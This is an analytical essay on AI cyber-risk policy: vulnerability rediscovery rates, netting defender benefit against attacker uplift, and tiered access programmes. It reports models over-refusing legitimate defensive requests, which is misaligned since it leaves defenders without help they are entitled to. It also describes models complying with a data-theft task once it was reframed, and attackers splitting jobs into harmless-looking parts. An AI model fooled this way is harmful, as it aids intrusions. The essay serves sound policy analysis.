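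To estimate p, Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from a public database and checked whether people found fewer new flaws in a program as it aged. A decline would mean that the supply was running out and that two people searching the same program would be likely to find the same flaw. Rescorla found no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Even the analysis most favorable to the case for finding flaws gave a half-life of several years, so half of a program's flaws would still be undiscovered after that time.

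Rescorla also argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, reporting flaws brings the harm forward, and most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. If people discount future losses by 3% a year, discovery by an attacker has to cause losses 12% larger than discovery by a researcher before reporting is worthwhile. At a discount rate of 12%, the losses have to be 52% larger. Rescorla doubted that the difference was that large, partly because some observers thought that secret flaws leaked within about a month.

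Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort, and suggested moving some of that effort into faster patching and recovery. On this argument, defenders come out worse on net. A developer that counts every flaw its model helps patch as a benefit ignores that attackers might never have found the flaw, and that they can learn where to look from the patch.

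But Rescorla limited the conclusion to the routine publication of known kinds of flaw, and said that research on automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. He also acknowledged that the data were poor. When a critic on a mailing list objected that researchers tend to find the same flaws as each other, Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) collected better dates for when flaws entered one system, OpenBSD 2.2, and when somebody found them, because the dates in Rescorla's database were often wrong. Two statistical models that fitted these data indicated that the supply of flaws was shrinking. Ozment also used Microsoft's patch announcements to show that different people often found the same flaw within a fairly short time.

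A later analysis with more data confirmed that the supply of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD was shrinking, though more slowly than Ozment first thought. OpenBSD is an unusually favorable case because its developers have long prioritized security. The evidence therefore does not refute Rescorla's inequality, but it casts doubt on the claim that p is close to zero.

### How often two people find the same flaw

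Ablon and Bogart (2017) had better data for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, their study for the think tank RAND. They obtained 14 years of records on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of exploit developers, who keep such flaws secret. They worked out how long each flaw stayed secret and how often somebody else found it and made it public.

In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's collection. They disclosed 0.87% within 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. The exploits had a life expectancy of 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

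*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports a higher rediscovery rate. More than one person had found the same flaw in 12.7% of cases overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. These are revised figures, as Herr and Schneier (2017) had acknowledged two mistakes in the July version in *What You See Is What You Get*.

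The two studies measure different things, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. Herr and colleagues estimate the risk that a second party finds the same flaw, while Ablon and Bogart compare a secret collection of flaws, like one an intelligence agency might hold, with flaws that become public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that their rediscovery rate may be low because people who look for flaws to exploit in secret may examine different code with different methods.

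Putting these rates into Rescorla's inequality shows how costly secret attacks would have to be before reporting a flaw reduced harm.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Secret attacks must cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, one year | 5.76% | 16 times as much as public attacks |
| Herr and colleagues, overall | 12.7% | 7 times as much |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 times as much |
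| Ablon and Bogart, 14 years | 40% | 1.5 times as much |

These multiples are rough because none of the rates measures exactly Rescorla's p, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw at any time while people use the software. Still, a developer that wants to count patched flaws as a benefit can't assume that attackers would have found most of them.

Ablon and Bogart also found that the exploits in their collection lasted for years, whereas Rescorla thought secret attacks would be short because flaws leaked within about a month. This supports the defenders' side, because a flaw that an attacker can use quietly for seven years may do far more damage than a public wave of attacks that ends when system owners install a patch. However, some of the exploits may have lasted so long because their holders used them sparingly. The data therefore suggest that a defender's discovery is less likely to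 matter than many people assume, but can matter a great deal when it does.

Nobody in these studies had a model like Mythos Preview. If attackers and defenders run the same model on the same code, they may find many of the same flaws, so p could rise sharply. At a p of 80%, reporting a flaw is worthwhile if secret attacks would do just a quarter as much damage as public ones.

This supports netting less than it might seem to. If attackers find a flaw only because the developer released the model, patching it prevents harm that the release would have caused, but doesn't reduce the harm that existed before. To push the success rate below the original 10%, defenders have to fix flaws that attackers were already using or would have found without the model. But if attackers would soon have had an equivalent model anyway, early patches for flaws found because of the release are also a real benefit.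 The case for netting therefore depends heavily on how soon attackers would have had such a model.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government faces a similar choice each time one of its agencies finds a zero-day. It can tell the vendor, so that everyone gets a patch, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying and other operations while the public stays exposed. It decides through a formal procedure that dates from the Obama administration, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the interests at stake). According to Ablon, officials consider the flaw itself, the product that contains it, who might exploit it, and how useful it is in operations.

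Supporters of deciding by net risk can cite this procedure as a precedent. Officials weigh the danger of leaving a flaw open against what the government can do with it, rather than applying a fixed rule such as "always report" to every case. Both choices can lead to harm.

The precedent also shows how much the decision depends on the rediscovery rate, which is uncertain. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything from the National Security Agency's stockpile. Using Ablon and Bogart's figures, they might keep nearly every flaw secret, while the Android rate gives them a stronger reason to disclose.

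Ablon and Bogart did not settle whether flaws should be kept secret or reported. They thought a small overlap could justify secrecy, because fixing one flaw would protect the public only modestly if many others remained. But they also described the opposite view, that any chance of an adversary finding the same flaw is reason enough to report it when the consequences could be severe. Herr and colleagues urged policymakers to examine the downsides of secrecy more rigorously.

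Critics doubt that the procedure works well. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait have argued that it "is ill-equipped to resolve these questions", which they consider complicated technical and operational dilemmas. Others think agencies can find ways to avoid the procedure, according to the security company Pindrop.

An AI developer's task is harder in some respects. Officials judge one known flaw, and if they keep it secret they can still report it later. A developer must judge all the flaws a model might find in software the developer has never examined, and cannot take back what attackers have already learned. The precedent therefore supports public officials weighing benefits against harms, but gives a company less reason to trust its own estimate.

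### How the balance changes with scale

So far, the question has been whether one more discovery by a defender helps, but a powerful model lets both sides make thousands more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, the increase helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A border wall illustrates the idea. If a country walls off half of its border, an invading army can go around, so the wall achieves little. Walling off the other half closes the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first.

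In software, the gaps are flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find D. If each side searches at random, the share of flaws that defenders have missed is (N − D) / N. The expected number of zero-days left to attackers is therefore:

A × (N − D) / N

Take a program with 100 flaws and let both sides find the same number.

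| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days left to attackers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 18.75 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 18.75 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only 10 flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. As both sides search more, attackers gain zero-days until each side has found 50 flaws. Beyond that, further searching leaves attackers with fewer zero-days, because defenders already know about so many of the flaws attackers find.

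Garfinkel and Dafoe's model helps reconcile Rescorla with his critics. They regard it as consistent with his argument when effort is low, because a flaw that a defender finds is then unlikely to be one an attacker would have found. The argument no longer holds when effort is high.

The yearly overlap that Ablon and Bogart measured gives a rough baseline from before powerful AI. If defenders and attackers each find about 6 flaws in 100 during a year, attackers end up with 5.6 zero-days. If a new tool doubles both sides' discoveries to 12, the attackers' total nearly doubles to 10.6. Defenders would have to find far more flaws before further equal improvements reduced that total. The 40% overlap over the full 14 years is much closer to that turning point.

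Garfinkel and Dafoe applied their model to automated tools. They noted that these tools may find more of the same flaws than people do, which would help defenders. If each side searches the program with 100 flaws at random and finds 50, attackers have 25 zero-days. If defenders have also found four fifths of the attackers' 50, attackers have only 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, and suggested collecting data on how often different tools find the same flaws.

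In the long run, they expect defenders to win if they can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add new ones. This supports the optimism behind deciding by net risk, but it leaves open how long defenders will take to get there and how much damage attackers will do in the meantime. A developer that releases a model before then may eventually make the world safer but still increase harm for years.

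The theory also assumes that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it, but real defenders often fail to meet this assumption. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it local defense superiority, meaning that a defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop attacks there. They contrast software with missile defense, where interceptors sometimes miss and defenders may be unable to block every path to the target. If both sides fire more missiles in the same proportion, more get through, and the advantage may never shift to defenders.

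Software that is patched slowly has some of the same weakness. Suppose defenders find all 100 flaws and publish a patch for each, but owners install the patches on only half their machines. Attackers then have no zero-days left, but they can still use all 100 flaws on the unpatched half.

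## The case for letting defender benefit decide only who gets access

Of the three choices for Model Z, giving it only to defenders led to the least harm. That result suggests a compromise between ignoring defender benefit and subtracting it from the harm. On this view, a model that crosses the capability threshold counts as dangerous however much good it could do, and the developer must keep the harm it adds under a fixed limit. The developer pursues the benefit separately, by giving verified defenders more of the model's cyber ability than the public gets.

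The hospital example shows how a fixed limit on added harm differs from deciding by net risk. Model X's developer tolerated at most $5 million of added harm, and giving the model only to the makers of hospital software added $2 million. Suppose a group of small hospitals also applies. They would avert $5 million of damage, but they protect their accounts poorly, so attackers would cause another $4 million. If the developer decided by net risk, it would admit them because total harm would fall by $1 million, but under its fixed limit it turns them away because added harm would reach $6 million.

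Benefit still matters in choosing among applicants. If two groups would each add $3 million of harm and the limit leaves room for only one, the developer picks the one it expects to avert more damage. If it picks the wrong group because it overestimated what that group would achieve, the added harm is still within the limit. If a developer instead decides whether to release a model by subtracting expected harm from expected benefit, the same mistake could lead it to release one that does more harm than good.

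### Differential access

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) call this kind of strategy differential access. It favours defenders by influencing who can use advanced cyber capabilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank where both worked on the idea, has proposed three approaches, and its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends that governments support them. Developers promote the widest possible use of modest capabilities and manage access to stronger ones through tiers. They deny access by default to the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would give ordinary criminals the abilities of a state, and make exceptions for a few defenders.

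Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time to respond but doesn't cure the disease. They note that openly downloadable models have tended to lag the best ones by about eight months. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Defenders therefore have roughly that long to find flaws, write patches and install them, or restricting access will only have postponed the attacks.

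### How OpenAI's programme works

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone who plans to fix them or someone who plans to exploit them. OpenAI can't tell which from the wording, so it checks the person as well as the request. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks on a defender's own systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, OpenAI introduced the tiers together with a model trained for security work.

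An individual can apply only for Blue. OpenAI describes these steps:

1. The applicant needs a paid account and turns on stricter account security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message.
2. They register a physical security key, a small device for signing in whose credentials nobody can copy to another machine.
3. They verify their identity.
4. OpenAI reviews the application. Passing the earlier steps doesn't guarantee approval.
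5. Once approved, the user switches Daybreak on when they need it. Otherwise the ordinary safeguards apply.

Companies apply through an administrator and may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the model. OpenAI weighs identity, risk and intended use. It also uses defender benefit to choose recipients, by considering the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

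Approved users mostly get fewer refusals, but they need more vetting to get this on stronger models. For example, Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red approval reduces them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red approval also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, while GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval. Approved users still face some blocks, and they may not test systems without the owner's permission or pass their access on to customers.

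### How Anthropic's programmes work

Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview to a small group that it selected. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that companies and foundations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation would use the model to secure their software, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, it added about 150 organisations, which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations for which it would be catastrophic if an attacker compromised their code. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

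The Cyber Verification Program is open to applications. It used to have a single tier and cover only Anthropic's less capable models, but since October 6, 2026, it has had three tiers and included Mythos. Members of Project Glasswing move to the highest tier, Specialized Access.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and attest that they have certain security controls, which for Red Team Access include background checks on staff. A company's own attack-testing team must also prove that the company has a security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within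 two days and Red Team Access within two weeks. It sets no target for Specialized Access, because it reviews each applicant together with the US government.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, assessing reported flaws |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Simulated attacks, developing exploits |
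| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Simulated attacks, developing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Anthropic still forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference. It normally keeps records of members' use to look for misuse. A security firm that wants to use the model on a client's systems needs another approval.

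### The example with restricted access

Under a general release, Model Z raised attacks from 1,000 to 1,500 a year. Suppose the developer instead gives it only to verified defenders, and leaks and misuse raise attacks to just 1,100. As before, each successful attack costs $10 million, and patches reach 75% of systems after six months, which cuts the success rate from 10% to 5.5%.

In the first six months, attackers make 550 attempts and cause $550 million of damage. In the second six months, they make another 550 and cause $302.5 million. The total is $852.5 million, compared with $1,000 million if the developer withholds the model.

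| Case | Attempts in the first year | Harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | $1,000m |
| General release | 1,500 | $1,162.5m |
| Restricted access | 1,100 | $852.5m |
| Restricted access, full leak after three months | 1,400 | $1,062.5m |
| Restricted access, full leak after six months | 1,300 | $962.5m |

Besides this total, a developer with a fixed limit also has to check the harm it adds, leaving out the effect of the patches. Without the patches, 10% of the 100 extra attempts would succeed, causing $100 million of damage. If the developer's limit were $50 million, it would have to tighten access further, even though total harm falls by $147.5 million.

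The result depends on how well the restrictions hold. With the same patches, the first-year gain disappears if attempts rise above about 1,290. In the last two rows of the table, attackers get the same use of Model Z as they would under a general release, but later. A leak after three months eliminates the gain because attackers get the model before anyone has installed the patches, while a leak after six months leaves some of it.

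The example also assumes that the extra attackers are no more dangerous than the others. Approved users may be skilled professionals who know their employer's systems from the inside. If each of the 100 extra attempts did about three times the average damage, they would cancel the gain.

The assumption about patches has more room for error. Restricted access still breaks even if the chosen defenders protect fewer systems than the general public would, as long as coverage reaches about 30% after six months. A general release with the same delay would not break even in the first year, even with 100% coverage, because attackers would do $750 million of damage before the patches arrived and another $300 million afterwards.

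### Weighing each request

Tiers sort people, but a developer can also sort requests. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each request on five dimensions:

- *Offensive action contribution* is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- *Offensive risk* is the harm that could follow if the person asking is an attacker.
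- *Technical complexity* is the level of expertise in the answer.
- *Defensive benefit* is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation.
- *Expected frequency for legitimate users* is how often honest users ask for something similar.

The ratings ignore what users say about their intentions, because attackers can lie. Security experts developed the dimensions by writing harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and rating them. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but that a sensible policy might treat differently, and revised the scheme until they could find no other obvious pairs.

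One request was to search a company's cloud storage for files with names containing words such as "password", copy them and delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused it when it had one introduction but complied when the same task had another. The experts judged that complying would carry out central steps of a theft. They rated the risk as medium and saw little defensive benefit and few legitimate uses. A policy based on those ratings would treat both versions the same way.

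Linder and colleagues give three example policies to show how a developer could turn ratings into rules. The strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It rules out helping to secure a company's DNS settings, which direct internet traffic to the right computers, because the experts rated the risk as medium. The two looser policies allow that request. Only the most permissive allows a request to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about traffic to certain addresses. Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three, so a developer still has to decide how much risk a given benefit is worth.

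The evidence consists of worked examples and expert ratings. It includes no large-scale test of whether the scheme stops more attackers or helps more defenders. Experts sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. Attackers can also split a job into harmless-looking parts, as they did in an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

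A developer that allows a medium-risk request because it would help defenders is netting benefit against harm on a small scale. To keep a fixed limit on harm, the developer would also have to add up the harm from all the risky requests it allows. The ratings don't provide that total, because they describe the harm from one answer, not the number of attackers who will ask. Linder and colleagues suggest combining the ratings with tiered access, so that users who have passed more checks get a more permissive policy. A developer could then set a separate limit for each tier.

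### Safeguards that slow defenders

Most people who defend computers don't belong to an access programme, and the public safeguards can get in their way. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. All were legitimate, but three models refused, or answered vaguely or evasively, in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack and 34.3% for analysing malware.

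The models refused requests that mentioned authorisation more often than those that didn't (21.8% versus 11.6%). Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the mention and left the task unchanged, the refusal rate for those requests fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

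The models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the underlying problem remains, because attackers and defenders still use the same words. This is a reason to verify people outside the conversation. A model can't check what a stranger types, but a developer can check an ID and a company registration and then loosen the safeguards on that person's account. Defenders who don't apply or are rejected still face the ordinary refusals.

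### Small organisations and other countries

Anthropic estimated in June 2026, when Project Glasswing had about 200 members, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run critical systems with too little money and too few security staff. Cost is another obstacle. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models.

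One reply is that small organisations can benefit without using the model. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every clinic that installs the update is safer. Developers can also provide the model's results without letting users direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return a specific result, such as a suggested patch. Users cannot ask such a product for an exploit. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because a report of a flaw can still help an attacker. OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security companies and industry bodies.

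These routes don't supply the staff to install patches or supervise a new tool. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to identify the defenders most in need, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to help. They cite a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospitals. A general release wouldn't give a hospital those engineers either, so the lack of staff is a weaker argument against restricting access than it first appears.

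Defenders abroad have a stronger complaint. In June 2026, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had received Mythos and the EU had been offered it, while the rest of the world was excluded. Anthropic expanded access that month to organisations in more than 15 countries, which still left out most of the world. Governments can also cut off access. The US government at one point ordered all access to Mythos 5 suspended under its export control rules. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) urges developers to create schemes that preserve access for allied countries' cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when governments restrict everyone else.

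### Leaks and false identities

Within weeks of launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through one of its vendors' systems. According to Fortune (2026), the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Based on the figures for Model Z, an early leak like this is the most damaging kind, because defenders haven't yet had time to patch.

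Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI had to correct a technical error in its verification process and remove access from the individual Blue accounts that the error affected. Anthropic relies partly on organisations' own statements that they have the required security controls. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricted models become valuable targets, and that protecting them depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner.

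Supporters can reply that restrictions only have to keep most attackers out. One group with a stolen account can do less harm than all criminals could with a public model, and the developer can close the account when it notices. Physical keys, caps on the number of users and records of what users do all make misuse either harder to carry out or easier to detect. But this reply works only if the developer includes realistic leaks in its estimate of added harm. A developer that assumes no leaks will think the added harm is within its limit when it isn't.

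### Who chooses the defenders

A company that controls access to the best security tools influences which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A firm without access has to compete with rivals whose products may find more flaws. The developer also has a commercial interest in who gets access, because approved firms may be large customers.

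Published criteria help, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have application procedures, but both companies keep a good deal of discretion. OpenAI won't explain the checks behind a failed individual verification. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These may be sensible ways to limit misuse, but a rejected applicant can't easily tell whether the reason was security or business.

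Anthropic has suggested that an independent body could eventually take over large security projects of this kind. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to set a strategy for access, because it has secret intelligence on attackers and knows which systems its agencies depend on. Government involvement would make the choice of who gets access less commercial, but foreign defenders would then depend on the US government's priorities as well as a company's.

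## The charge that netting is an unfalsifiable escape clause

A company that chooses which defenders get a model usually also estimates how much good they will do with it. If the company may subtract that estimate from the expected harm, its safety rules contain something like an escape clause. The charge is that the estimate is also unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be wrong.

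The charge combines four complaints. The first is that developers don't name a result that would show the benefit fell short. The second is that expected benefit grows with capability, so the limit on acceptable attacker uplift rises as models improve. The third is that critics have to prove harm, while developers may assume benefit. The fourth is that the company that profits from a release does the calculation. The best-known critics of AI companies' safety rules have mostly focused on broader issues than netting in cybersecurity, so some of these complaints have no prominent advocate.

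### No result counts as failure

Suppose a developer releases a model because it expects defenders to gain more than attackers, and a year later break-ins have risen by 20%. The developer can claim that break-ins would have risen by 40% without the release. If break-ins had fallen, it could have claimed credit. Nobody can check either claim unless the developer recorded beforehand what it expected to happen without the release.

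Events can also be ambiguous. In October 2026, people disclosed so many critical software flaws that the month became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026) reconsidered an earlier view after these events in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert mentioned a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were strained, and commented that this "seems like the system working". That may be right, since they were still responding. But it would also have been good news if they had been idle, so the responders' workload can't show whether an optimist was wrong.

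The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Mowshowitz feared that pointing to less careful rivals would become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead. His complaint is about marginal risk rather than defender benefit, but an excuse that fits every case is a flaw in either argument. He said that an extended pause that required Anthropic to sacrifice something important would prove his fear wrong. A developer that relies on defender benefit could name a similar test.

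### The limit rises with capability

A model that finds more flaws for attackers also finds more for defenders. If a developer assumes that benefit always grows in proportion to harm, netting will never stop a release. In an invented example, each model is ten times as useful to attackers as the one before, and the developer always estimates that defenders will avert 20% more harm than attackers add. The estimate of averted harm is 25% too high each time, so every model actually adds more harm than it averts.

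| Model | Attackers add | Defenders avert, as estimated | Defenders avert, in fact | Actual change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40m | $48m | $38.4m | +$1.6m |
| Second | $400m | $480m | $384m | +$16m |
| Third | $4,000m | $4,800m | $3,840m | +$160m |

All three models pass. The same relative error does a hundred times as much damage by the third model, when a limit would have been most useful.

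Mowshowitz reports a similar worry about Anthropic's new policy from Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models. Painter was concerned that giving up fixed thresholds might have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which no single moment sets off an alarm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, warn that undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant" could lead to "ever-shifting thresholds" as models improve. Neither warning is about defender benefit, but netting would give a developer one more reason to move its thresholds.

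However, a careful estimate of benefit would not always rise as fast as capability, because people still have to install the patches. If the second model finds ten times as many flaws but owners install only twice as many useful patches, defenders avert about $77 million in losses while attackers add $400 million. Under netting, the developer could not then release the model. The limit rises indefinitely only if the developer ignores such bottlenecks.

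OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, so the threshold did delay a release. In November, OpenAI gave a security version, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers and rated it Critical. OpenAI's results, given in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), illustrate how defender benefit and attacker uplift grow together. The model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier model, and found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity.

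OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected defenders without redrawing its highest threshold to keep the model below it. A model can therefore reach that threshold and still go to customers. The release doesn't show that OpenAI subtracted benefit from risk, because it also fits a policy in which benefit decides only who gets access.

### Unequal standards of proof

A developer can make netting favour release by discounting harm more heavily than benefit. Suppose a model writes 100 exploits and finds 100 flaws for defenders to patch. The developer reasons that attackers still need to find targets and avoid detection, so only ten of the exploits will lead to break-ins. It then counts all 100 patched flaws as break-ins prevented, so the model appears to prevent ten times as many break-ins as it causes.

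But attackers would never have used most of those flaws. If they would have used only ten, the model prevents ten break-ins and causes ten, so the apparent advantage came entirely from discounting only one side.

This complaint is about how netting could be abused, and developers do not always require proof of harm before applying safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule this out.

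Some people make the opposite complaint, that regulators and developers assume harm and ignore benefit. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for several years without completely changing how attackers work. Both complaints imply that a developer should apply the same standard of evidence to benefit as to harm, whether it counts only proven effects or plausible ones too.

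### The developer does the calculation

Mowshowitz makes this complaint most directly, although about AI risk in general. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic has largely given up fixed barriers to release and will now make arguments it finds reasonable and "decide that the benefits exceed the risks". On this view, people outside the company can only decide how far to trust its leaders.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes part of its purpose as ensuring that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports an initially negative reaction to the loss of the pause commitment, mainly because the loss makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections and added regular reports on overall risk. The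 policy's section on external review covers the choice of reviewers, their access and the contents of their reviews.

A respectable argument for leaving companies some discretion is that they don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy at Anthropic, made this argument. It is a good reason to let a developer revise a bad rule, but a weaker reason to let the developer be the only judge of whether its own forecast came true.

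### Refusing to count benefit is also a forecast

Supporters of netting can reply that withholding a model also rests on a forecast. Someone who withholds a model to reduce harm is predicting that attackers would have gained more from it than defenders. That prediction is just as hard to test as the developer's claim, because whoever makes it can credit the decision to withhold if no disaster follows, and can argue that a release would have made the disaster worse if one does.

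Saxe argues that this forecast is wrong. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, while defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. Saxe also expects attackers not to rely heavily on models that companies monitor, because they can download models that are only a few months behind.

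Some existing evidence counts against that last prediction. Jackson and colleagues describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's model in 2025 to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. At least some attackers were therefore willing to rely on a monitored model.

A developer could also test whether withholding a model allowed attacks that a release might have prevented. Suppose it withholds a model for a year, during which attackers carry out 40 major break-ins through software flaws. The developer then confirms that the model's training data did not reveal those flaws and asks it to look for flaws in the old versions of the software. If the model finds the flaws behind 12 of the break-ins, a release might have prevented up to 12 of them, depending on how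 many owners would have installed a patch in time.

This reply works against someone who withholds a model because they expect that to be safer, but not against someone who wants a fixed limit on added harm for reasons of fairness, since counting break-ins can't show that those reasons are wrong.

### What a checkable claim would contain

A developer can better answer the charge by publishing enough detail before release to make its estimate testable. The table uses Model Z, the invented model from earlier sections. Before its release, attackers made 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeeded, and each success cost $10 million.

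| What the developer must state | Example for Model Z |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Without a release, harm would stay at $1,000m a year |
| Period | Three years from release |
| Expected patch coverage | 75% of affected systems after six months |
| Attack indicators | At most 1,500 attempts a year, with a success rate of 5.5% once the patches are in place |
| Standard of evidence | The same discount for exploits that attackers may never use and flaws they may never have found |
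| Outside judge | An institute with access to incident data and no share in sales |
| Result that reverses the decision | Patch coverage below two thirds after six months |

The last figure follows from the others. Over three years, harm without a release would be $3,000 million. With a release, attackers cause $750 million of damage in the first six months, before anyone has installed a patch. For the release to do no more harm overall, attackers can cause at most $2,250 million of damage, or 225 successful attacks, in the remaining two and a half years. They will make 3,750 attempts in that time, so the success rate must be no higher than 6%. Attacks succeed 4% of the time on patched systems and 10% on unpatched ones, so at least two thirds of systems must have the patches.

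The result of this test depends heavily on the period chosen. Over two years, the same calculation gives a minimum coverage of about 74%, so close to the 75% the developer expects that an ordinary error in measuring coverage could give the wrong answer. A developer that chose the period after seeing the results could therefore make a failed forecast appear to pass.

Patch coverage has to be one of the tests because the number of break-ins changes too slowly and varies too much to be the only one. Without Model Z, there would be about 50 successful attacks every six months, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 36 to 64. With Model Z and 75% coverage, the expected number is about 41, well within that range. If coverage stayed at 75%, the improvement would take about two years to stand out from chance. The recorded count may also rise because defenders with better tools notice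 break-ins they used to miss.

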